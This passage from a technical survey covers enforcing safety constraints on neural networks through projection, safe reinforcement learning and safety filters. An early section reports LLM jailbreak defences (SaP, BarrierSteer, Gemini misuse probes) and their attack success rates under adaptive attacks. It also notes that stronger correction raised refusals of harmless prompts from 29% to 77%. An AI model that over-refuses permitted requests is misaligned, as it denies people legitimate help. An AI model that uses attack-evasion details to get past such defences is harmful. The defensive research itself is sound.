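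SaP avoids part of this problem because its safe and unsafe examples in the attack tests both come from answers to attacks. It still does worse on unfamiliar requests. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained SaP on 320 harmful behaviours and tested it on 80 others. They say that some earlier tests included behaviours from the training set. They also tested their own method, BarrierSteer, which uses neural networks to learn curved boundaries. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with results for the adaptive attack in brackets.

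| Model | No correction | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 (70) | 8.0 (67) | 0.0 (53) |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 (72) | 6.9 (76) | 1.3 (2) |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 (74) | 23.9 (70) | 0.8 (20) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 (62) | 5.4 (63) | 0.7 (25) |

SaP still helped on three of the models but not on Llama2, and it had almost no effect on the adaptive attack. Increasing its correction strength on Gemma didn't help, so the learned boundary is probably at fault.

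BarrierSteer learns functions b(h) that should be positive for safe activations, and merges them into one. At an unsafe activation, it takes the change u since the previous token and replaces it with the nearest change that satisfies

∇b·u + αb ≥ 0,

where α sets the strength. This is a half-space in u, so the correction is a short formula. It took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP's 100 gradient steps. In a separate test on Qwen2, flat boundaries with the same formula cut the rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 2.9%, and curved ones cut it to 0.9%. Curvature therefore helped, but flat boundaries did most of the work.

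Tran and colleagues prove that, in a simplified local model of how activations change, each correction multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α). With their usual α of 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1%, so the theorem can't explain the large fall in harm. They also state that the guarantee depends on the learned function matching the intended meaning of safety.

Correction can change the model's behaviour a great deal, even though the base model's weights stay the same. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%. Even a light correction can weaken the model in ways its MMLU score doesn't show. SaP and BarrierSteer both left Qwen2's MMLU score almost unchanged but roughly halved its score on school mathematics problems, from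 24.9% to about 13%.

A learned boundary may also add little to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Uehara and colleagues tested a polytope on 482 prompts. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. That is a poor trade unless harmful requests are common or answering them would do great damage.

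### Detecting unfamiliar cases

More varied training data makes learned boundaries more reliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that a simple classifier averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens can make up all of a short prompt but only 0.1% of a 100,000-token prompt. Using the highest score instead of the average helped, but the classifiers also needed varied training data to do well on other kinds of prompts.

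The researchers got the best results by sending uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, to a full language model. The combined system missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Google now uses such classifiers in Gemini. The classifiers detect harmful requests but don't correct activations, and they did not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

For robots, another approach is to treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. A classifier learns from labels which predicted states are failures. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the planner considered driving into it, the world model predicted that the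 car would jump to a safe place, so the plan looked safe.

Their filter measures how much several trained prediction networks disagree and requires that disagreement to stay below a limit, so a plan has to be both safe and familiar. The researchers set the limit from past data, using the conformal method used for margins. But that data contains only familiar cases, so the guarantee covers how often the filter accepts a familiar movement, not how many new hazards it catches. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and makes the filter more cautious as the errors grow.

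Making a filter stricter can't compensate for a learned representation that omits the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share a point in the representation. Any boundary then puts both on the same side, so a filter that blocks the unsafe state also blocks the safe one. In the paper's tests, a separate network trained to represent safety reduced this overlap the most. The filter built on that network blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

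## What correction costs in accuracy

A safety correction can also bring an output closer to the right answer. If the safe region is convex and contains the right answer, projection never increases the Euclidean error. This holds even if the right answer is unknown. If either condition fails, projection can make an accurate model's outputs less accurate.

### Why projection can reduce the error

Let t be the true answer, y the raw output and P(y) its projection onto a convex region that contains t. The step that brings y to the boundary never points against a further step to a safe point, so

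(P(y) − y)·(t − P(y)) ≥ 0.

The raw error y − t is the sum of y − P(y) and P(y) − t. Expanding its squared length gives

‖y − t‖² = ‖y − P(y)‖² + ‖P(y) − t‖² + 2(P(y) − y)·(t − P(y)).

The last term is zero or positive, and dropping it leaves

‖P(y) − t‖² ≤ ‖y − t‖² − ‖y − P(y)‖².

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared length of the correction. Min and Azizan use the triangle with corners y, P(y) and t to prove that the error can't rise. The angle at P(y) is at least 90 degrees, so the opposite side, from y to t, is the longest.

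Suppose the rollover limit is again y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4, the true answer is (2, 0) and the network predicts (3, 3). Projection moves the prediction to (2, 1), which reduces the error from 3.16 to 1. The squared error falls from 10 to 1, a drop of 9, which is more than the drop of 5 guaranteed by the inequality.

The argument works for each input separately, so the safe region can change with the input. Over a test set, the mean squared error falls by at least the average squared length of the corrections. An engineer can calculate this minimum improvement without labels, provided the constraints are right.

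But projection can still make a single component less accurate. If the true answer were (3, 0.5), the raw output (3, 3) would have the correct turn. Projection would introduce an error of 1 in the turn while cutting the error in the speed from 2.5 to 0.5.

Projection can also increase other measures of error. If the true answer is (2, 1) and the prediction is (1, 2), projection gives (0.8, 1.6). The Euclidean error falls from 1.41 to 1.34, but the largest error in any component rises from 1 to 1.2. Min and Azizan show that with n outputs, projection can multiply this largest error by at most √n. The choice of units also matters. If the projection weights some outputs more than others, the guarantee applies to an error with the same weights.

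### When the true answer is outside the region

Projection can make a prediction less accurate if a constraint is wrong. Suppose the rollover limit is too strict for a particular car, and the network correctly returns the best command, (3, 3). Projection then moves the command to (2, 1), which is 2.24 away.

Non-expansiveness limits the damage. The projections of y and t are no farther apart than y and t themselves, and P(t) is at a distance d from t, where d is the distance from the true answer to the region. By the triangle inequality,

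‖P(y) − t‖ ≤ ‖P(y) − P(t)‖ + ‖P(t) − t‖ ≤ ‖y − t‖ + d.

The error therefore grows by at most d. In the example, the raw error is zero and d is 2.24, so the error grows by the maximum, 2.24.

Like a constraint that is too strict, a safety margin can exclude true answers near the boundary. The bound still holds if d is the distance from the true answer to the tightened region. For example, if the true answer (2, 1) is on the boundary and the fixed margin is 0.5, then d is 0.5. Projection moves a perfect prediction to (1.78, 0.55), raising its error from zero to 0.5. It moves the poor prediction (3, 3) to the same point, lowering its error from 2.24 to 0.5. Without the margin, projection would have moved (3, 3) to the true answer.

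Near a sharp corner, the distance d from the true answer to the tightened region can be much larger than the margin. For example, if the turn and the speed must also be at least zero, correction with a margin of 0.5 moves a perfect prediction of (4, 0) to a point 2.18 away from the true answer. If the true answer is in the tightened region, d is zero and the margin can't increase the error.

The proportional margin is cheaper. With ŷ = y + (1+α)Δy, the same expansion as before gives

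‖ŷ − t‖² ≤ ‖y − t‖² − (1 − α²)‖Δy‖².

For any α up to 1, this correction never increases the error, as long as the region is convex and contains the true answer. With α = 0.1 and a true answer of (2, 1), the prediction (3, 3) moves to (1.9, 0.8), which has an error of 0.22. The safe region in Yang and colleagues' method usually isn't convex, so this guarantee rarely applies to the corrected targets they use for repair.

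### When the region is not convex

Suppose a single output y must satisfy |y| ≥ 1, the true answer is −1, and the model predicts 0.1. The nearest safe value is 1, which has the wrong sign, so projection increases the error from 1.1 to 2.

Because the true answer t is itself safe, the safe point nearest to the raw output y is no farther from y than t is. The corrected output is therefore at most twice as far from t as y was. This holds for a safe region of any shape, so a very accurate prediction remains fairly accurate after projection.

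The factor of two depends on finding the nearest point, which methods for curved boundaries may fail to do. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann warn that projecting onto a linearised constraint can add a large error when the raw output is far from the true boundary. While training a network on labelled data, their program makes one trial projection and, if this increases the error, discards it and uses the raw output. This test needs labels, so it can't protect the network after training.

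### Corrections that don't pick the nearest point

Even when the safe region is convex and contains the true answer, a correction can greatly increase the error if it doesn't move the output to the nearest safe point. For example, under the rollover limit and the almost parallel limit y₁ + 1.9y₂ ≤ 100, HardNet's formula moves (3, 3) to (98, −47). If the true answer is (2, 0), the error rises from 3.16 to about 107.

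Min and Azizan prove that if the true answer t satisfies the limits At ≤ b, their correction increases the error by a factor of at most 1 + 2κ, where κ = ‖A⁺‖‖A‖. The raw output y exceeds any limit by at most the corresponding entry of A(y − t). The correction multiplies these excesses by A⁺, so its length is at most κ times the raw error ‖y − t‖. The factor 1 + 2κ allows for both upper and lower limits.

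The number κ is the condition number of A, which is the ratio between the most and the least that A stretches a vector, counting only vectors perpendicular to every vector that A sends to zero. In the example, κ is about 96, and the error grew by a factor of about 34. If the rows of A are perpendicular and equally long, κ is 1 and the formula is the same as ordinary projection. *SOC-Net* handles cone-shaped constraints with a similar correction and proves a tighter bound for it, in which the error grows by a factor of at most κ.

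Anchor methods can increase the error too. With the badly placed anchor (0, 1.9), bisection moves (3, 3) to (0.12, 1.94). If the true answer is (3, 0.5), the error rises from 2.5 to 3.2. With the settings in the earlier example, Soft-Radial Projection would add an error of 0.45 even to a perfect prediction of (1, 1), unless the network had learned to compensate.

### Choosing the right class

Many networks choose the option with the highest score, and their accuracy is the share of inputs for which they choose correctly. Projection can make a network choose wrongly even when it reduces the Euclidean error in the scores. Suppose a rule caps the score for class A at 0.7. The true scores for A and B are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network returns 0.9 and 0.8, so it correctly chooses A. Projection lowers the score for A to 0.7 and leaves B at 0.8. The error falls from 0.42 to 0.32, but the choice changes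 to B, which is wrong.

The self-correcting layer by Leino and colleagues is guaranteed to keep the network's original top prediction whenever the safety rules allow it, a property they call transparency.

Their accuracy theorem assumes that, for every input, the rules allow some output in which the correct class scores highest. The layer keeps the original network's top class whenever the rules allow it, so under this assumption it never turns a right answer into a wrong one. When the rules forbid the top class, the layer must choose another, which may be the correct one.

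Enforcing rules that forbid the correct class on some inputs can lower accuracy. The layer can lose a correct answer only where the rules forbid the network's correct prediction, so accuracy falls by at most the share of inputs where this happens.

Leino and colleagues' tests could not detect such a loss, because no test input required changing the network's choice. One of the ACAS Xu rules allows the network to choose only "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so correcting a violation always changes the advisory, but the network never broke this rule on the test inputs. The network that predicts vehicle collisions was 99.9% accurate with and without the layer, while ART reached 96.8% on the same task.

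### What a corrected network can represent

Constraints could also reduce accuracy by making the right function impossible to learn. Min and Azizan point out that a network that always returns the same safe number satisfies its constraints but is nearly useless. They prove that their layer doesn't limit a network in this way.

Their starting point is the universal approximation theorem. It states that a large enough neural network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Min and Azizan show that networks with the HardNet layer can do the same for any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. They assume that

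- every input has at least one safe output;
- the rows of A are independent at every input;
- A changes continuously with the input.

The proof uses the error bound. Since A changes continuously over a closed and bounded set, the layer multiplies the Euclidean error by at most a fixed number K for every input. Adding the layer to a plain network that is within ε/K of the target therefore gives a network within ε of it. For exact projection onto a convex region, K is 1.

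Several other corrections have similar theorems. The theorem in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) covers projection onto convex constraints with a weighted distance. SOC-Net's theorem requires the projection to vary continuously with the input. Schneider and Kuhn prove a similar theorem for Soft-Radial Projection, whose outputs can approach a target on the boundary but never reach it.

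These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't give the network size needed for a given accuracy. One version of HardNet's theorem gives a sufficient width for ReLU networks, which is the larger of the number of outputs and the number of inputs plus one. With four inputs and two outputs, five neurons per layer are enough. But the network may need a huge number of layers, and this version only guarantees a small average error, so the error could still be large at a few inputs. A large K is also a practical problem, because the plain network may have to be K times as accurate as the corrected one.

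A finite network trained with the layer can therefore be less accurate than a plain one. When Min and Azizan's training points covered the whole interval, HardNet's error was 0.06 and the plain network's was 0.04. The difference must come from training the two networks separately. Applying the correction to the plain network's outputs would have left the error at 0.04 or below, because the true function satisfies the constraints at every input and the formula is an exact projection when there is a single output and a single constraint. In a harder version with upper and lower limits and only ten training points, the errors were 0.15 for HardNet and 0.14 for the plain network, well within the variation between runs.

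Lastrucci and Schweidtmann also got mixed results when they compared separately trained networks. In a chemical process simulation, the mean squared error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ with their layer and 0.76 × 10⁻⁷ without it. In a problem about blending fuel streams, the error was 61 with the layer and 64 without it.

In another of their tests, the training labels were noisy and biased towards the limits, so some broke the constraints. The error, measured against the true, noise-free values and relative to their spread, was 7.84% for a plain network, 7.16% with the layer and 6.86% with a penalty. The penalty gave the most accurate network, but 4% of its outputs still broke the upper limit. Measuring against noisy labels can make a correction look harmful, because moving an output back into the region may take it farther from a label that lies outside it.

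### Error with and without correction on the same model

Researchers have to compare a model's outputs with and without a correction to isolate its effect. *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (2026) makes this comparison for a recurrent network that forecasts traffic and labour data. The table gives the mean squared error over a sequence of forecasts.

| Correction after training | Traffic | Labour |
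|---|---|---|
| None | 366 | 934 |
| Nearest point (least squares) | 322 | 816 |
| Bottom-up | 304 | 766 |
| Top-down | 404 | 3,740 |

Projection, which moves the forecasts to the nearest point that satisfies the equations, reduced the error by 12% to 13%. A reduction is expected when the true data also satisfies the equations. Bottom-up correction, which keeps the most detailed forecasts and adds them up to get the totals, reduced the error by 17% to 18%, so the nearest point was not the most accurate one. The variation between runs was about as large as these improvements, or larger, so their exact size is uncertain.

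Top-down correction increased the error on both datasets and quadrupled it on the labour data. It also left 54% of the violation in place on the traffic data and 95% on the labour data.

The theorem for convex regions doesn't apply to molecules, because atoms must stay a minimum distance apart, which makes the safe region non-convex. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) tested projection on Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules by refining them over many steps. Projecting during these steps removed the collisions between atoms, and accuracy was still statistically indistinguishable from that of the unmodified model.

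Projection worked much better during generation than after it. A single projection of the finished structure removed only 14% of the targeted violations, and 22% of the resulting structures were physically valid, compared with 100% for projection during generation. Adjusting finished structures with Phenix, a program that improves their geometry, made them more valid but less accurate. Accuracy fell most where the original prediction had been best.

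The largest improvement is in networks that predict how a physical system changes while conserving a known quantity. In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (2026), for networks trained with projection, applying it reduced error by 93% on average. A sham correction of the same size increased error by about 3%, so the benefit came from the direction of the correction.

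But the 93% reduction is measured against the same networks with the projection switched off. In that state, they had on average 27 times the error of networks trained without projection. A 93% reduction from that level still leaves about twice the error of the ordinary networks, although this is a rough estimate because it multiplies averages. Most of the apparent improvement came from removing errors that training with projection had allowed the networks to make.

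## What correction does to learning

An engineer can train a network with the projection in place, or train it freely and add the projection afterwards. Adding it afterwards is simpler because the training algorithm doesn't change, and the same correction can serve many networks. But the network then can't learn to account for the correction. Schneider and Kuhn's layer, for example, gave much better results after further training with the layer in place than when they just added it to a finished network. However, a network trained with a projection may stop learning from some of its mistakes.

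Most research on this choice concerns reinforcement learning. At each step, a controller observes the state of a system, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a reward or penalty. The goal of training is to find the policy with the best total over time, usually with less weight on later rewards and penalties. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, whose output Q(x, u) estimates the long-run result of taking action u in state x.

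### The nearest safe action may not be the best

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) examines what happens when projection follows Q-learning, which estimates the long-term cost of each action and chooses the action with the lowest estimate. If that action is unsafe, projection replaces it with the nearest safe one. This may not be the safe action with the lowest estimated cost, because the cost can rise faster in some directions than in others and projection considers only distance.

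Suppose that in some state the long-run cost is (u₁ − 2)² + 9(u₂ − 2)², and an action is safe if u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. The cheapest action is (2, 2), which is unsafe. Projection moves it to (1, 1), where the cost is 1 + 9 = 10. Changes to u₂ cost nine times as much as equal changes to u₁, so it is better to keep u₂ close to 2 and reduce u₁ further. At the best point on the boundary, trading a little of one for the same amount of the other no longer helps, so the two slopes are equal:

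2(u₁ − 2) = 18(u₂ − 2).

Combining this with u₁ + u₂ = 2 gives (0.2, 1.8), where the cost is 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6. This action is farther from (2, 2) than the projection is (1.81 compared with 1.41), but its cost is 64% lower.

For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and choosing the safe action with the lowest Q. They prove this is the best safe policy if Q is correct for all safe actions. Training must also consider only safe actions when estimating the cost of later steps. Otherwise, Q will be based on unsafe actions the controller can never take.

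This method also avoids a problem with missing data. A controller that takes only safe actions gets no data on unsafe ones, so its Q estimates for them are guesses. The action with the lowest Q overall may be one of these unsafe actions, and then there is no particular reason to choose the safe action nearest to it.

Minimising Q over the safe region can be much harder than projecting, since a neural network's Q may have many local minima. A weighted projection is easier. In the example, a weight of 9 on changes to u₂ would give exactly (0.2, 1.8). But the right weights depend on Q and can differ from state to state.

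### Training with the correction in place

Ordinary projection can also return the best safe action if the network outputs a suitable raw action. In the example, the raw action (1.2, 2.8) projects to (0.2, 1.8), the best safe action. A network trained with the projection in place could learn to output (1.2, 2.8).

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about learning with a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. A state counts as safe only if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, and an action counts as safe only if it is certain to lead to another safe state. The theorem is that if a policy trained with a perfect filter comes within ε of the best return possible under that filter, then using it with the same filter gives a return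 within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

The theorem holds because any policy that runs through the filter takes only safe actions, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy also passes through the filter unchanged, so it is available during training. Neither step requires the filter to choose the nearest safe action, so the theorem covers projection and many other corrections.

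Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues among the sources of a "common misconception" that filtering limits performance. But the two results are compatible. Gros and colleagues describe a loss that occurs when the learning algorithm ignores the correction, and they present ways to avoid it.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the system and the filter don't change over time, and that every training episode starts in a safe state. It also assumes a perfect filter, which is the hardest condition to meet. If a cautious filter required u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 in the example, the lowest possible cost would rise from 3.6 to 8.1, and training could not reduce it. The theorem describes the result of successful training, but not how long training takes or whether a particular algorithm will succeed.

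Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated taking each proposed action and then following a learned fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the car could then reach a safe stop. The other filter used a network to estimate whether an action was safe. The researchers trained each controller five times per task.

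No run with the simulation filter had violations. Runs with the network filter had some, but fewer than runs with either method without a filter. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation filter also learned fastest and reached the highest return, probably because the filter kept the car away from the wall while the agent learned to drive fast. The benefit was smaller on the goal task, where the shortest route was often safe anyway.

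These results suggest that a good but imperfect filter can be enough. They don't test projection, because both filters replaced an unsafe action with the fallback policy's action instead of the nearest safe one. The comparison methods also had no filter, so the experiment doesn't measure the loss from adding a filter only after training.

### The gradient through a projection

Many algorithms improve a policy by gradient steps, which require the effect of a small change in the raw action on the final cost. For a half-space a·y ≤ b, projection subtracts [(a·y − b)/‖a‖²] a from an unsafe action y. If y changes by a small step v, then a·y changes by a·v, and the corrected action changes by v − (a·v/‖a‖²) a. The derivative is therefore the matrix

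I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

A step v parallel to the boundary has a·v = 0, so the matrix leaves it unchanged. The step v = a becomes a − a = 0. By the chain rule, training multiplies the gradient of the loss at the corrected action by this matrix, which removes the gradient's component along a.

In the cost example, a = (1, 1) and the corrected action is (1, 1), where the gradient of the cost is (−2, −18). This gradient is the sum of (−10, −10), parallel to a, and (8, −8), parallel to the boundary. The correction removes the part parallel to a, leaving (8, −8). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers u₁ and raises u₂ by equal amounts. The raw action moves from (2, 2) towards (1.2, 2.8), and the corrected action moves from (1, 1) towards (0.2, 1.8). Losing the part parallel to a does no real harm here, because the best safe action is on the boundary.

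Losing part of the gradient matters when the best action is inside the safe region, not on its boundary. Suppose a car's speed limit is 2, the network proposes 3, and the best speed is 1.5. In one dimension, the derivative of the corrected speed with respect to the proposed speed is 1 − a²/a² = 0, where a is the constraint's coefficient. Proposals of 2.9 and 3 are both corrected to 2, so the gradient doesn't push the network toward a lower speed. The network can keep proposing 3 indefinitely while the car drives at 2.

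Gros and colleagues show that with several active linear constraints, the matrix is NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along which all the active constraints keep their values. At a corner of a two-dimensional region there is no such direction, so the signal vanishes. A curved boundary also changes the size of the remaining signal. For example, with the tyre's disc of radius 2 and a raw action of (3, 0), a small sideways step in the raw action moves the corrected action only two thirds as far.

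Leaving the matrix out of the calculation makes the gradient biased. In the cost example, training would then also push the raw action outwards, in the direction (10, 10). The projection cancels this push in that state, but because the network uses the same weights in every state, the push can change its actions in states where no correction takes place.

The missing signal also helps explain why the climate networks trained with projection did so badly when researchers switched the projection off. If the projection always removes an error, training does not teach the network to avoid it.

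### Many proposals, one action

When the safe region is a half-space, all unsafe actions on a line perpendicular to its boundary project to the same point. If the region has a corner, a whole wedge of unsafe actions projects to that corner. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and studied how it affects two ways of training with a projection.

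One way to train with the projection is to treat it as part of the environment. The algorithm records the raw action and the reward that followed, and the critic has to learn the effect of the correction from this data. The other way is to make the projection the last layer of the policy, so that the critic evaluates corrected actions and training differentiates through the layer. The best possible return is the same for both, because a policy whose raw actions are all safe behaves identically in each.

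Aliasing affects the two placements of the projection differently. With the projection in the policy, the derivative removes the signal along the direction a exactly. With the projection in the environment, a perfect critic would rate all proposals along a that project to the same action equally, so its estimate would be flat in that direction. A real critic is approximate, and its estimate usually has some slope. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that this imperfection can help a policy learn where an exact critic would give no guidance.

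Some policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution, and training raises the probability of actions that turn out well. Projection complicates this because it moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe region, so the corrected actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still correct if the algorithm uses the probability of the uncorrected action together with the result of the corrected one. The algorithm doesn't need the derivative of the projection.

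Markgraf and colleagues prove that if the critic also evaluates only states, not actions, treating the projection as part of the policy gives the same updates as treating it as part of the environment, given the same starting weights. A2C, which they used in their tests, is one algorithm of this type.

Random choice also makes aliasing less harmful. Suppose the speed proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of them are below the limit of 2, so the algorithm can discover that slower driving is better. If the mean were 6, only about 3 in 100,000 would be below the limit, and learning could stall.

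### Penalising the size of the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the projection changes an action:

penalty = w‖y − P(y)‖²,

where w is a chosen weight. With w = 1 and a speed limit of 2, a proposal of 3 incurs a penalty of 1 and a proposal of 2.9 incurs 0.81, so the network now has a reason to slow down. This penalty doesn't have to keep the system safe, because the projection does that. A poor choice of w can slow learning or worsen the final policy, but it can't cause a violation.

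In principle, the penalty doesn't change the best behaviour either, because a policy that proposes the best safe action needs no correction and so incurs no penalty. But when the best action is on the boundary, a random policy will often propose actions outside the safe region, so the penalty encourages it to keep its average proposal further inside than the task requires.

If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't restore the missing derivative. Researchers have instead added the penalty directly to the training objective for each action. This moves proposals only as far as the boundary. As the proposed speed falls towards 2, the penalty shrinks to zero, and the policy still gets no signal that 1.5 would be better.

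Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the total of all future penalties from the raw action. It can favour actions that avoid later corrections and so lead the policy into the interior of the safe region. OptLayer, the 2017 system for robots, instead made two updates, one for the raw action with a penalty and one for the corrected action. Soft-Radial Projection avoids aliasing by design.

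Markgraf and colleagues compared these approaches on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering to a goal past obstacles. They used A2C and TD3, whose policy gives a single action for each state.

Without penalties, TD3 did clearly better on three tasks when the projection was part of the environment than when it was part of the policy. On the pendulum, the two versions performed similarly. Several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge, which is consistent with the missing signal preventing learning.

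Penalties removed most of this difference. TD3 with the projection in the policy, using the better of two penalty methods for each task, matched or exceeded TD3 with the projection in the environment and a reward penalty. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where safe actions also tend to be good ones. The penalty on each action did better on the steering task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best action is usually on the boundary of the safe region.

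This comparison somewhat favors the penalties, because the main results show each penalty method at the best of four weights. On the pendulum, a large penalty weight in the reward made performance much worse. But differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, though faster layers such as Πnet might reduce this. For most projects, it therefore makes sense to start with the projection in the environment and a modest penalty.

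For A2C, a reward penalty improved performance greatly on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly on the energy task, but made it slightly worse on the steering task. This may be partly because the penalty pushes a random policy to stay away from the boundary.

### Projection, replacement and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared projection with two simpler methods, replacement and masking. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that may be unrelated to it. In the main comparison, the substitute was a random safe action. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. For continuous actions, the paper's masking method rescales the full range of actions to fit a box inside the safe region.

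The benchmark consisted of a pendulum and a quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. The researchers trained controllers with five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and ran each setup ten times. All three corrections used the same set of safe states, from which a controller can always remain safe despite the disturbances.

No controller with a correction left the safe set. Ordinary controllers on the same tasks still violated safety constraints after their performance levelled off. The corrected controllers also started with higher rewards and learned about as fast or faster. On the quadrotor, replacement achieved the highest average reward of the three corrections and intervened much less often than projection.

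The results also depended on which action the algorithm recorded after a correction. It could record the raw action, the raw action with a penalty, the corrected action, or both the penalised raw action and the corrected one. Recording the raw action with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty for each correction was enough. On the quadrotor, this option also beat the average of the ordinary controllers.

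Recording the corrected action was a particular problem for PPO, which is designed to train on data from its current policy. The policy might hardly ever have chosen the corrected action. On the pendulum, where the best possible reward is zero, most trained controllers averaged between −0.06 and −0.15. PPO with projection and recorded corrected actions averaged −1.14 for continuous actions and −0.52 for a fixed list of actions. The projection was still changing 76% and 28% of the actions, respectively, so the policies had not learned to propose safe actions consistently.

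Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless an engineer already has the constraints in a suitable form. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection with no solution, so it needed a backup. Projection also puts the corrected action on the boundary of the safe region, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step and could leave almost none after several unsafe proposals in a row. They suggest projecting to a learned distance inside the boundary instead.

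Both of their tasks favour replacement, however, because the goal was to hold the system at a balance point well inside the safe set, so a random safe action from the interior often helped. A vehicle that has to pass close to an obstacle is a harder case for replacement, because a random safe action could send it far off course, while the nearest safe action keeps it close to its planned path.

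## What the guarantees cover

Papers on correction often say that a method "guarantees" safety, but some of these guarantees cover every output and others cover only an average. Even the strictest may not cover what happens after the next action.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The strictest guarantee is that every output satisfies the constraint exactly. Projection onto a half-space, HardNet's formula and ConstraintNet's weighted averages all provide it. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* also aims for it by training its second network to be safe for all inputs. These guarantees assume that the constraint is right, that some output satisfies it and that the arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ above 0.3, so the output (0.1, 0.2) fails the test y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.3. A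 tiny margin usually covers such errors, but a formula with nearly parallel constraints can amplify them, just as it amplifies noise.

Iterative methods such as Πnet guarantee that every output is safe to within a tolerance, provided the program runs for enough rounds. A controller with a deadline may have to stop early. Errors within the tolerance can also add up over a plan. If each step can add an error of 1 millimetre, the position after 100 steps may be wrong by 10 centimetres.

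A weaker guarantee is that the constraint holds on average. *Stochastic Safe-Set Projection* (2025) estimates a linear approximation of the safe region from a batch of outputs, then projects the whole batch onto it so that the outputs satisfy the constraint in expectation. The evidence is preliminary, since the paper tests the method on synthetic toy problems and appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2025) that took abstracts of two to four pages.

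A batch of outputs can meet a limit on its average even if one output is dangerous. Suppose the average speed of ten cars must be at most 2, and nine of them propose 1 while the tenth proposes 13. The average is 2.2, so projecting onto the nearest batch that meets the limit lowers every speed by 0.2. The nine slow cars then drive at 0.8, and the tenth still drives at 12.8. Limits on averages are better suited to rules about groups, such as a fairness rule that a lender must approve two groups at similar rates.

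The fourth guarantee applies to a fixed network that a program has checked on every input in a stated domain. Yang and colleagues run this kind of check after repairing a network. The network's outputs then need no correction during use, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the domain. For example, one of their collision avoidance rules applies only when the other aircraft is far away, so a network that passes the check could still give the forbidden ranking when the aircraft is closer. The check also no longer applies if the network is trained further.

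Any of these guarantees may hold only with a stated probability, as those from conformal margins do. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for reinforcement learning methods with hard guarantees during both training and use. They place the 2018 safety layer by Dalal and colleagues in the probabilistic group, because it learned its model from samples.

### Safe now, unsafe later

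An action can satisfy every constraint and still make an accident unavoidable. A car travelling at v = 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of b = 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. If the car is 30 metres from a wall, it satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 10 m/s.

Projection onto this rule would not help. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the car moves about 2 metres between actions, so a correction that checks only the next position would leave every command unchanged until the car was about 2 metres from the wall.

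Gros and colleagues distinguish between the constraint that must hold at each moment and the set of actions that keep the system safe at all later times. Projection should use this set of actions. According to *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019), a common way to approximate the set is to check each action over a limited number of future steps.

For the car, a state keeps a safe future open if the distance to the wall, d, is at least v²/(2b). An action is safe if it leads to another such state. Suppose the controller chooses a braking rate u once a second, and the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. A second later its speed will be 20 − u and its distance 25 + u/2, so the action must satisfy

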